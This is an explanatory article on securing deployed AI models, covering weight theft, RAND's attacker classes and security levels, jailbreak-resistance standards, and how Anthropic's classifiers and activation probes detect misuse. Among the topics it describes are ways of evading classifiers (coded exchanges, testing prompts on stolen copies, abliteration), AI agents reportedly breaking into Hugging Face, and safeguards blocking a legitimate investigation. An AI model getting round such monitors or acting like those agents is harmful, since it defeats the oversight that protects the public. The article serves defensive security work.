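# Security requirements for deployed AI systems: jailbreaks, weight theft and service disruption

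## What does a deployed AI system consist of, and what can go wrong with it?

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the computers, software and staff that let other people use it. The model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it without the owner's involvement. Many developers therefore keep the weights on machines they own or rent and sell access over the internet. Customers send text to the model and receive text back.

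Much of the work of securing a deployed AI system is the same as for any online business, such as protecting passwords and keeping software up to date. Three dangers concern the model more directly. The first is a jailbreak, in which a user finds an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should refuse. The second is theft of the model's weights. The third is service disruption, in which an attack or accident makes the service unavailable or too slow to use. No company can defend against all of these without limit, so it has to decide how strong each defence must be. One common method is to identify the attackers and what they could do, and then require enough protection to stop them.

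### One request, step by step

When a biology student asks a hosted model why her yeast culture keeps dying, the service first checks her account, using a password or, for software that calls the model directly, a secret key. An attacker wants somebody else's account, preferably one in good standing, because some accounts can get more from the model than others. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the defences around its Claude Opus 4 model, includes exemptions from some of the blocking for organisations that have passed a vetting process, so a login stolen from a vetted laboratory is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cyber requests from accounts that the company judges to be higher risk.

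The question then passes through a safeguard classifier, a separate model (or a probe inside the main one) that checks inputs and outputs and blocks forbidden ones. Anthropic built its classifiers by training language models on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. At launch, they covered only biological weapons. An attacker tries to make a forbidden request look like a yeast question. The classifier can also block people who have done nothing wrong. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that after AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified the victim's own investigation as an attack and blocked it.

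Next the text reaches the model, which runs on accelerators, chips built for the large matrix multiplications that produce each word. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on protecting models while they run, explains that these calculations require direct access to the input, the weights and the output. Methods for calculating on encrypted data are still too immature for models of this size, so all three exist in readable form somewhere in the hardware, and there is more to steal here than at any other step. A thief could copy the weights, while a saboteur might change them in place. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, part of a public guide to AI security, lists such tampering separately from theft because it alters how the live model behaves. A less skilled attacker can try to keep the chips so busy that nobody else gets an answer. Jailbreakers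 also target the model, because the training that makes it refuse some requests is stored in the weights.

The accelerators often belong to a cloud company, which adds another party to trust. In a conventional set-up, the infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which is written for customers of its hosted models. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by using hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator during processing.

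An output classifier also checks the model's answer, which matters when a harmless-looking question has drawn out a harmful reply. An attacker tries to get the harmful content past the classifier in a form it fails to detect. If the model can run code or use other software, there are actions to check as well as text. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's reasoning and actions and stops activity that appears unauthorised.

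The student then receives her reply. A jailbreaker is after the reply itself, but ordinary replies are also valuable in bulk because a rival can train a new model on them, which is called distillation. Some buyers don't need to use the service themselves. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

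Finally, the provider logs the exchange. Anthropic runs a second set of monitors over such logs. These can be slower and more accurate because no customer is waiting for them, but they run too late to stop the conversation they examine. Some attackers want to avoid leaving a pattern in the logs, and others want to steal them. OWASP points out that prompts can contain company secrets, that data linking a prompt to a named person makes a leak worse, and that ideally no input would be kept. But these monitors work only on what the provider has kept, so each provider has to balance monitoring against the risk of a leak.

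Much of the system is outside the path of a request, including staff laptops, the tools that build and update the software, and any backups of the weights. A thief may find one of these easier to attack than the serving machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can expose weights that are well protected on the serving hardware.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

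Security engineers usually sort harms to a computer system by the property that the harm destroys. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Weight theft breaks it, as does a leak of the student's question. Integrity means that nobody without permission can change the data or how the system behaves, so tampering with live weights breaks it. Availability means that the service works when its users need it, and disruption breaks it. The usual definitions of availability for AI are a little narrow. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attacker who denies other users "timely and consistent access". It covers only attacks, but customers lose the service whether the cause is a hostile flood of traffic or a failed cooling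 pump.

A jailbreak fits this scheme badly. The attacker logs in, enters a prompt through the normal interface and receives an answer. The attacker does not change the weights, read secret files or disrupt the service for other customers. The system has run as its engineers built it, but somebody has misused it. OWASP similarly distinguishes jailbreaks from "agent escape", in which an AI agent uses tools or reaches systems outside its permitted scope. A jailbreak on its own overrides the safety constraints but stays within that scope.

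Vassilev and colleagues give the deliberate circumvention of an owner's restrictions, which includes jailbreaks, its own category, "misuse enablement". Jailbreaks could also count as integrity violations, which they define as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives, since refusing to help with a weapon is surely one of those objectives. A separate category is useful in practice because a jailbreaker needs only query access, the ability to send inputs to the model, which every customer has. Stronger access controls do not help against someone the company has let in. A requirement about jailbreaks therefore has to concern what a user can get out of the service, and it mostly protects people who are neither the company nor its customers.

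### Threat, attack vector, requirement and control

Discussions of how strong the defences should be often confuse the terms threat, attack vector, requirement and control. In a village pharmacy that keeps morphine in a back room, the threat is a burglar who wants the morphine. An attack vector is one distinct way of getting at it, such as the back window, a copied key or an assistant who takes bribes. A requirement specifies what the pharmacy must withstand, and from whom. For example, a burglar with hand tools must need at least twenty minutes to reach the morphine, because the police need fifteen to arrive. A control is a measure that helps to meet the requirement, such as bars on the window or a safe.

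Choosing controls before setting a security requirement can leave some routes of attack unprotected. For example, a homeowner might install excellent window bars but forget about the key. Starting with the requirement makes this mistake less likely because it covers every route. It also lets the owner choose how to meet it, such as with a heavier safe instead of a faster alarm, and gives an inspector something to test.

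The same words apply to an AI company. The threat that Anthropic addresses in the security half of its report is theft of the weights by anyone from hacktivists to organised criminals, with the most capable state attackers out of scope. Its requirement is that the company be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It considers six attack vectors:

- malware, phishing or theft aimed at employees' devices
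- tampering with outside software and suppliers that the company relies on
- break-ins at offices and coercion of staff
- weaknesses in servers and cloud services
- people with limited access who widen it
- the removal of the data itself, over the network or through another service

The company set more than 100 new controls against these. One requires any employee who needs the weights to get time-limited approval from a second person when requesting access. Another is an egress cap, which limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company regards this cap as experimental.

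Anthropic's requirement uses an adverb where the pharmacist's uses a number, so deciding whether the company has met it takes judgement. Some lists of controls include no requirement at all. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from an American research organisation, pairs controls directly with threats in its table for deployed weights. For example, it recommends encrypting the weights in storage and in transit to reduce the likelihood of model theft. This is sound advice, but it is the same for a start-up worried about careless staff as for a company that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service, and neither could tell from the pairing when it has done enough.

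### Theft is permanent, an outage ends

How much protection a system needs depends partly on what damage remains after a failure. After an outage, the operator can repair the fault and restore the same service. The harm to customers who depended on it can be severe, but it stops growing once the service returns. A jailbreak can be only partly remedied. Anthropic aims to strengthen its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot take back the answers the model has already given.

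Stolen weights cannot be recovered in any useful sense, because the thief can keep copies. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, notes that a model then among the strongest in the world has permanently leaked at least once, and perhaps twice. The two leaks involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which RAND says was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text somewhat shorter than a word), according to an estimate from the same period. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together, but RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

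The thief's copy also lacks most of the safeguards, because the account check, the classifiers and the logs run on the owner's machines. The model's training to refuse is part of the weights, but anyone who controls them can undo it with further training. This is common practice with models whose weights are public. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search word "abliterated", the term for a model altered to stop refusing. The loss of monitoring especially matters to Anthropic because the help with weapons that it fears would come from long, repeated exchanges, and a thief can have as many of those as he wants with a stolen copy. A theft can also weaken the jailbreak defences of the original service while it is still running. According to OWASP, an attacker can experiment on the copy, without rate limits or monitoring, until he finds inputs that work, and then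 try them on the original.

Most of these requirements do not apply to models with published weights because, as RAND notes, securing particular copies has no value once anyone can download the model. Whoever runs such a model must supply the controls, because safeguards that the developer runs around its own service "are no longer universally enforceable", according to a Microsoft and NVIDIA paper reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

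### An example deployment for calculation

Some questions about theft and disruption require arithmetic, and using one set of figures makes them easier to answer. The deployment below is fictional.

| Property of the invented deployment | Value |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 1 trillion parameters (individual weights) |
| Storage | 1 byte per parameter, so 1 terabyte in all |
| Sites | 3 data centres |
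| Output of the whole service | 1 million tokens a second |
| Size of a token as text | about 4 bytes |
| Outgoing text, whole service | about 4 megabytes a second |
| Outgoing text per site, if the load splits evenly | about 1.3 megabytes a second |

The example's model size is realistic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, and RAND likewise assumes that leading models take up terabytes. Each of the three sites needs at least one complete copy of the weights to answer requests, so at least three copies exist. The example leaves out that a real operator would probably hold many more copies, run several models at once and see demand vary through the day.

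## How is a list of threats turned into security requirements?

The owner of the fictional deployment does not yet know whom to protect the weights from. The pharmacist could write a requirement about a burglar because most people have a rough idea of what a burglar can do. Attacks on model weights are less familiar. In its 2024 study, RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain tools that states use, or thought such tools were impossible.

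In its study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways they could reach the weights, estimated which classes could use each one, and used those estimates to assign protective measures to five security levels. It drew on written sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies. RAND applied this method only to theft, not to jailbreaks or service disruption.

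### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls each class an operational capacity (OC) and defines it by the people, time, money and access behind a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the company | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
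| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access; the insider has significant access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
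| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades, plus the state powers of OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

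Each row sets an upper limit, so on budget alone, a theft that costs a criminal group $50,000 is an OC3 operation, and one that costs a state $50 million is OC5. Because the classes describe operations, one attacker can appear in several rows. For example, a capable gang counts as OC2 when it attacks companies at random and as OC3 when it spends months on one of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

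RAND put criminal syndicates and resentful researchers together in OC3 because stopping either takes a comparable investment, though the two have little in common. The measures against them overlap only in part, so a company that wants to stop OC3 attackers has to adopt both sets.

RAND ranks attackers on a single scale, though it concedes that one scale cannot fully capture how they differ in money, skill and access. It does this because companies and governments want protection to increase in steps as models become more capable, and setting those steps requires some ordering of attackers. If a company faces an attacker who doesn't fit any level on the scale, such as a poor but well-connected one, it can still use the definitions to see where its own case differs.

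### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's list of attack vectors has 38 entries in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4), for example through a flaw that the victim has not yet patched
- compromising existing credentials (4), such as tricking an employee into revealing a password
- undermining the access control system (4), for instance with a hidden backdoor
- bypassing the main security system (3), often by finding a less protected copy of the weights
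- AI-specific attacks (5), including distillation
- difficult routes to data or networks (3), such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access (7), from a planted device to a military takeover
- attacks through suppliers (3)
- human intelligence (5), such as bribery and extortion

Some of these need very little money. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

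RAND included an attack vector if it found a real case in which the attack had worked. It also included vectors that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts testified to real cases that are not public. Readers can't check those cases. The list is still much better supported than a brainstormed one, because attackers have used the vast majority of the vectors.

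### From scores to security levels

The experts then helped RAND score each vector for each class of attacker. A score estimates the chance that one operation by that class of attacker succeeds against one arbitrary target. Scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent and a 5 means more than 80 per cent. An operation succeeds if it makes real progress towards the weights, even if the thief still needs several more steps to reach them. Taking over a random employee's laptop does not count if the laptop has no useful permissions.

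The estimate covers the attacker's willingness as well as ability. An armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, presumably because few states would risk one in a routine operation, even though many have the armed personnel to do it.

Each attacker class has a matching security level (SL), from SL1 to SL5. A measure against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 for that vector.

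| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

A lone hacker with $10,000 is unlikely to bribe anyone useful at an AI company, but a syndicate with $1 million has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of doing so. Measures against bribery therefore start at SL3, the first level for which RAND's benchmarks, its lists of recommended measures, include an insider threat programme.

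Side-channel attacks recover data from the physical by-products of computing, such as signals that a machine leaks. Criminals score 1 on these attacks and ordinary state operations score 2, so a company that aims only for SL3 can leave out defenses against them. At SL4, RAND's benchmark includes protection against the simplest of these attacks. At SL5, it adds stronger measures, such as noise that masks the signal.

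Sorting all 38 vectors by the same rule gives the following result.

| Level | What the system should do | New vectors at this level | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | 10 | Unpatched software, stolen passwords |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | 5 | Flaws unknown to the software's maker, tampered outside code |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | 14 | Bribery, extortion, wiretaps |
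| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions (OC4) | 8 | Side channels, armed break-in, spies who apply for jobs |
| SL5 | Plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations (OC5) | 1 | Military takeover |

SL3 adds more vectors than any other level and SL5 adds only one, so the rule explains very little of the difference between SL4 and SL5. Attackers at the highest level mostly use the same vectors as ordinary state operations but succeed more often. For example, the score for getting into a network with no outside connection rises from 2 to 4.

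RAND had to decide by other means how much stronger the defences should be. It says it developed the benchmarks in repeated consultation with experts, without a strict formula. For example, RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, but these figures can't be derived from the scores in the table.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores look more exact than they are. Some experts gave numbers, while others gave ranges or only comments, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND showed the experts draft scores and encouraged them to focus on the ones they thought were wrong. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, so for many cells RAND in effect treated silence as agreement. Seeing the drafts may also have biased the experts towards those scores.

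RAND overruled experts whose views contradicted the evidence. For example, it ignored claims that an attack was infeasible for criminals if criminals had already carried it out several times. This check is less useful against claims that an attack is feasible, because a lack of known cases doesn't prove them wrong.

RAND also told the experts to assume that the victim was an average technology company with only the protections of SL1, plus any particular defence that a vector targets. This makes sense for deciding which routes need guarding, but the scores don't measure how likely a syndicate is to get through the defences of a company that has adopted the whole SL3 benchmark. The experts made a further judgement that the benchmark is strong enough for OC3.

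The cut-off at 1 also does not account for repeated attempts, which RAND mentions in its notes on reading the scores. If a vector gives each amateur a 10 per cent chance of success, it scores 1, so SL1 need not address it. But if ten amateurs try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A famous company with many enemies should therefore be cautious about dismissing a score of 1, especially in the lower classes, where attackers are numerous.

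The experts' disagreement is a more serious problem. They largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary digital attacks, but much less about OC4 and OC5, or about physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. At the extremes, some experts thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Side channels were among the most disputed vectors. If the experts had settled on a score of 1 instead of 2 for OC4, the rule would have moved the measures against them from SL4 to SL5. A company following the method would then have had no reason to shield its machines against routine state operations.

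RAND has reasonable grounds for relying on judgement. Counting known attacks would make states look weaker than they are, because many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimating what an attack costs, another common method, can overstate the cost to states, according to RAND. A way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser might be priced at $500,000, but states build such tools once and use them many times, so the next attack costs them far less.

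RAND could also have left each company to assess its own threats, as general security frameworks increasingly do. It thinks this is acceptable when a company risks only its own money. But when a theft could harm the public, RAND wants companies and governments to agree on what "secure against criminals" means, and companies that make their own assessments can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what that security requires.

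These are good arguments for asking experts, but they don't make the answers about OC4 and OC5 more accurate. RAND suspects that its scores are too low, partly because states probably have methods that nobody else has discovered. It is reasonable to treat the levels up to SL3 as resting on a fairly solid consensus, and SL4 and SL5 as informed proposals. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors, including all five AI-specific ones, as likely to change very quickly.

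*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, applies a variation of this method to the techniques and know-how behind a model. Twenty experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it, and the researchers compared the two sets of answers to find levels that were too weak or too strong. Because the experts judged the defences too, this partly addresses the problem of the undefended victim.

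The scoring is cruder, however. The experts answered yes or no, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale, so a 3 may mean that the panel was split rather than that the attack works half the time. The numbers are therefore not comparable across the two studies.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also show how much security requirements depend on the asset being protected. They kept the five classes of attacker and identified 44 attack vectors. Some of these, such as careless former employees, are feasible even for amateurs, because an idea, unlike a terabyte of weights, can leak in a conversation. They accept that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how.

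### From a level to a checklist

In 2024, RAND said that its security levels were not a standard. The levels gave security teams a rough guide, but an auditor would have struggled to test a company against entries such as "general increased capacity".

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, turns one level into something much closer to a checklist. It identifies 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for the attackers SL3 covers, organised criminals and insiders, and lists 262 controls to counter those vectors. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them in stages within six to twelve months. By comparison, the 2024 benchmark had about 40 entries for SL3 on top of those for the two lower levels.

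The number of vectors has also changed. In the 2024 table, 29 vectors score above 1 for OC3, so RAND must have revised the list, the scores or the cut-off. One control often helps against several threats. In RAND's guide to the AI lifecycle, for example, restricting access to the weights by role counters four threats.

RAND adapted the 262 controls from Special Publication 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. It probably chose the catalogue because so many people already use it. US federal agencies generally follow NIST's process for managing risk, which tells them to select controls from this catalogue, and assessors know how to test for them. A company that builds on it can reuse the existing wording for access logs or visitor checks and put its effort into what is specific to model weights,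 such as how fast they could be transferred out of the building.

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues give much the same reason for choosing the catalogue in *SAFE-AI* (2025). They work at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation that maintains ATLAS, a public collection of techniques for attacking AI systems. When they wrote, NIST had not revised its catalogue to cover AI. They matched threats from ATLAS to existing controls so that assessment teams could keep their familiar procedures and change only the affected parts.

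SAFE-AI divides a system into four elements:

- the environment, meaning infrastructure, networks, computing and storage
- the AI platform, which includes the operating system and other software
- the model
- the data used to train and tune the model

Each risk must be addressed by at least one of these elements, and the guidance for the same control often differs between them. For example, a model trained on medical records might reveal them in response to a clever prompt, so Kressel and colleagues say the model itself counts as sensitive information. Existing rules against moving sensitive files to a less secure system then apply to the model too, which an assessor used to ordinary software might miss.

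The two projects use the same catalogue, but RAND starts with an attacker and works out how that attacker could steal the weights, while SAFE-AI starts with techniques and covers a wider range of them. SAFE-AI includes accidents as well as the poisoning of training data, which RAND leaves out because it seldom helps someone steal weights.

SAFE-AI has no equivalent of RAND's OC1 to OC5. An agency can learn from it which controls apply to an attack technique, but must decide by other means whether it faces anyone able to use that technique. SAFE-AI discusses the risk that remains after the controls are in place (residual risk), and leaves the organisation to accept it or deal with it in some other way, such as insurance. For a company worried about a particular thief, RAND's approach makes it clearer when to stop adding controls. SAFE-AI is more useful to a government office that has bought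 an AI system and must get it through an assessment.

A company cannot work out what to do first from a list of 262 controls or a table of matches. The 2024 interviews suggest that setting priorities is difficult, because the experts agreed more about which measures belonged in a level than about which provided most of the protection. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, addressed this problem in its *Threat Based Risk Profiling Methodology*. With a team from the Department of Homeland Security, it scored the catalogue's controls by how well they protect against, detect and respond to current threats, so that the most effective could come first. A similar exercise for model weights would help a company that can afford only 100 of the 262 controls.

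Work has also begun on SL5, the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses RAND's SL5 as the starting point for a standard for AI data centres that is meant to be easy to update and to reduce productivity as little as possible. Its basis is less settled than that of the SL3 catalogue because the experts disagreed widely about OC5.

A company can also become so absorbed in a fixed checklist that it stops looking at its own weaknesses. RAND pointed out this risk before it wrote a checklist of its own.

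### Choosing which attackers count

A company can use the method to work out what it needs to stop a given attacker, but not to decide which attackers it should stop. RAND treats that as a separate decision, which depends among other things on what the model can do and whether others already offer the same capabilities. In practice the company usually makes this decision itself, and changing a few words can change which attackers are covered.

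In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. One set of these, the ASL-3 Security Standard, requires it to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The standard covers attacks by employees, with exceptions listed in a footnote. Until May 2025, the footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning roughly the best agents a foreign government could recruit within the company. On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and called the change a minor revision. Later that month, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

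There is a fair case for the change. Researchers and engineers need to work with the model, and stopping a skilled insider who has turned against the company may mean taking access away from most of the others. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how far to go. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. It is also better for a company to narrow a promise than to break it, and Anthropic announced the new wording publicly.

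The company's security requirements still covered less sophisticated insiders. The controls it had planned in October 2024 included an insider threat programme and tests that simulate a malicious employee.

One objection to narrowing a requirement days before a company has to meet it is that outsiders cannot tell whether the company has reconsidered the threat or found that its defences were not ready.

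The exclusion also removes people whom RAND regards as a central danger. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. If such a person counts as sophisticated, the standard no longer covers the employee who could do the most harm. The experts in 2024 generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Protecting against insiders also helps protect against outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's laptop has the same access as the employee.

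The second case is stronger on the evidence available. Stopping skilled insiders is hard, but it was no easier when Anthropic wrote the earlier version. The controls it had planned would have been just as valuable under a requirement it admitted it could not yet fully meet. That admission would have kept the gap visible, whereas the amended footnote counts the same defences as compliance.

Competition may push other companies the same way. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. Nevo's example is Google DeepMind, which planned to reach SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By definition, SL2 does not cover criminal syndicates or insiders.

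## How well must a system resist jailbreaks, and how is that measured?

RAND's ranking of weight thieves by money, time and access is less useful for jailbreaks. Any customer can attempt a jailbreak, and anyone who finds a working prompt can post it online for people with no skill to use. A jailbreak requirement therefore has to cover both how long a working prompt stays available and what it can get out of the model.

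Developers do not require a system to resist every jailbreak, mainly because nobody has achieved that. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had broken the safeguards of every leading system it tried. Davies leads the institute's red team, the testers who play the attacker. A company could make jailbreaks rarer by blocking everything that resembles a forbidden request, but it would also turn away many biologists and security engineers. Running extra copies of the model doesn't help, because the same prompt works on all of them.

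### Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard accompanies its security standard for model weights. It covers models that might significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The standard requires Anthropic to make such a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" those abilities.

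In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company explains how it interprets those words. It aims to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone make and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in the way. It sets no precise numerical target because there are no solid real-world statistics for estimating the risk. It also says the safeguards need not be 100 per cent effective. Its policy asks for monitoring and rapid repair, which would be pointless if nothing could get through, and it thinks the burden of a stricter standard would far outweigh the benefit.

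This is a sensible reading, though "significant obstacles" is as loose as the "highly protected" of the security standard.

After consulting biosecurity experts from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere, Anthropic concluded that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the work is difficult and often fails. The standard is therefore aimed at universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on most forbidden requests in a domain, and especially at those that leave the model's abilities intact. It is not aimed at single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin, though the safeguards often block those too.

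Many jailbreaks make the model less capable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very difficult science questions. It normally got 74.2 per cent right, but only 49 per cent under one jailbreak and 32.3 per cent under another. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong would find the jailbroken model much less useful. The difference between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that impair the model less.

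Anthropic's assumption about weeks of help is more doubtful. A novice could ask dozens of questions in one afternoon and might leave with a plan good enough to follow alone. Anthropic admits that it is unsure about this, but argues that someone who spends months on a weapon is far more likely to benefit from repeated advice. That seems right for laboratory work that keeps going wrong. Anthropic accepts a lower level of protection against short exchanges, and against approaches to these weapons that it has not focused on.

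### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is its report's closest equivalent to the pharmacist's twenty minutes.

The share of days the model is exposed depends on how often people find a new jailbreak and how long the company takes to repair each one. If a repair takes five days, one new public jailbreak every 50 days leaves the model exposed for one day in ten, and one every 25 days leaves it exposed for one day in five. If a repair takes one day, the company can tolerate a new jailbreak every five to ten days for the same exposure, so quick repairs can partly make up for a weaker classifier.

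Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers to block a reported jailbreak in one to ten days. A language model writes many variations on the jailbreak, and the company trains the classifier to block them. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tried it on the newer half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but false alarms on a set of legitimate advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, so most of the delay comes from deploying it.

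Some flaws take longer to fix. When government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak, the company began to rethink the design of its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic allows weeks to months for such work.

Anthropic also has to learn of a jailbreak before fixing it. It pays $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, so a skilled tester who takes 50 hours to find one good enough for the maximum payment earns $520 an hour. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. The slower monitors that examine the logs help Anthropic estimate how often its classifiers fail.

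The exemptions for vetted organisations are part of the same plan, because researchers who can apply for access have less reason to look for a jailbreak. Anthropic still monitors the exempt accounts and can turn the classifiers back on.

Private jailbreaks are harder to deal with. Anthropic may be right that a weapon-maker is unlikely to find or buy one well before bounty hunters and hobbyists discover it too, but a secret jailbreak never appears in the count of public ones, and log monitoring is probably the only measure that would detect it.

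### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced the classifiers behind this standard in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the model may help with. It allows college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. In this first version, the input and output classifiers worked separately.

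Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that made the guarded model answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. However, the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

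Anthropic then held a public challenge in which participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on at least one question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. These figures may overstate how well the system that Anthropic deployed in 2025 resists jailbreaks, because it used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false alarms.

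### How the 2026 version works

When one classifier checks questions and another checks answers, a user and a model can evade them by agreeing on a code, because the model's answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question while the model is still writing. It was harder to get past but cost 50 per cent more to run than the two separate classifiers.

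A small classifier reads all the traffic first and passes about 10 per cent of it to the larger exchange classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the small classifier only escalates requests and never refuses them. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this arrangement cut the compute needed for exchange classification by a factor of 5.4.

In the final version, a linear probe does the screening. As a model writes, its layers produce activations, intermediate numbers that it normally uses and then discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

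p = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the layers, W is the list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe adds very little computation because the main model has already calculated the activations. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

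The probe has to score an answer before the model has finished it, which complicates training. Harmful exchanges usually start innocently, so a probe trained to treat every word of them as harmful would tend to flag innocent openings. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger the probe. They also weighted training toward the passages that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful.

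The probe escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, which Anthropic built from its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 55 per cent and the classifier at 45 per cent. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

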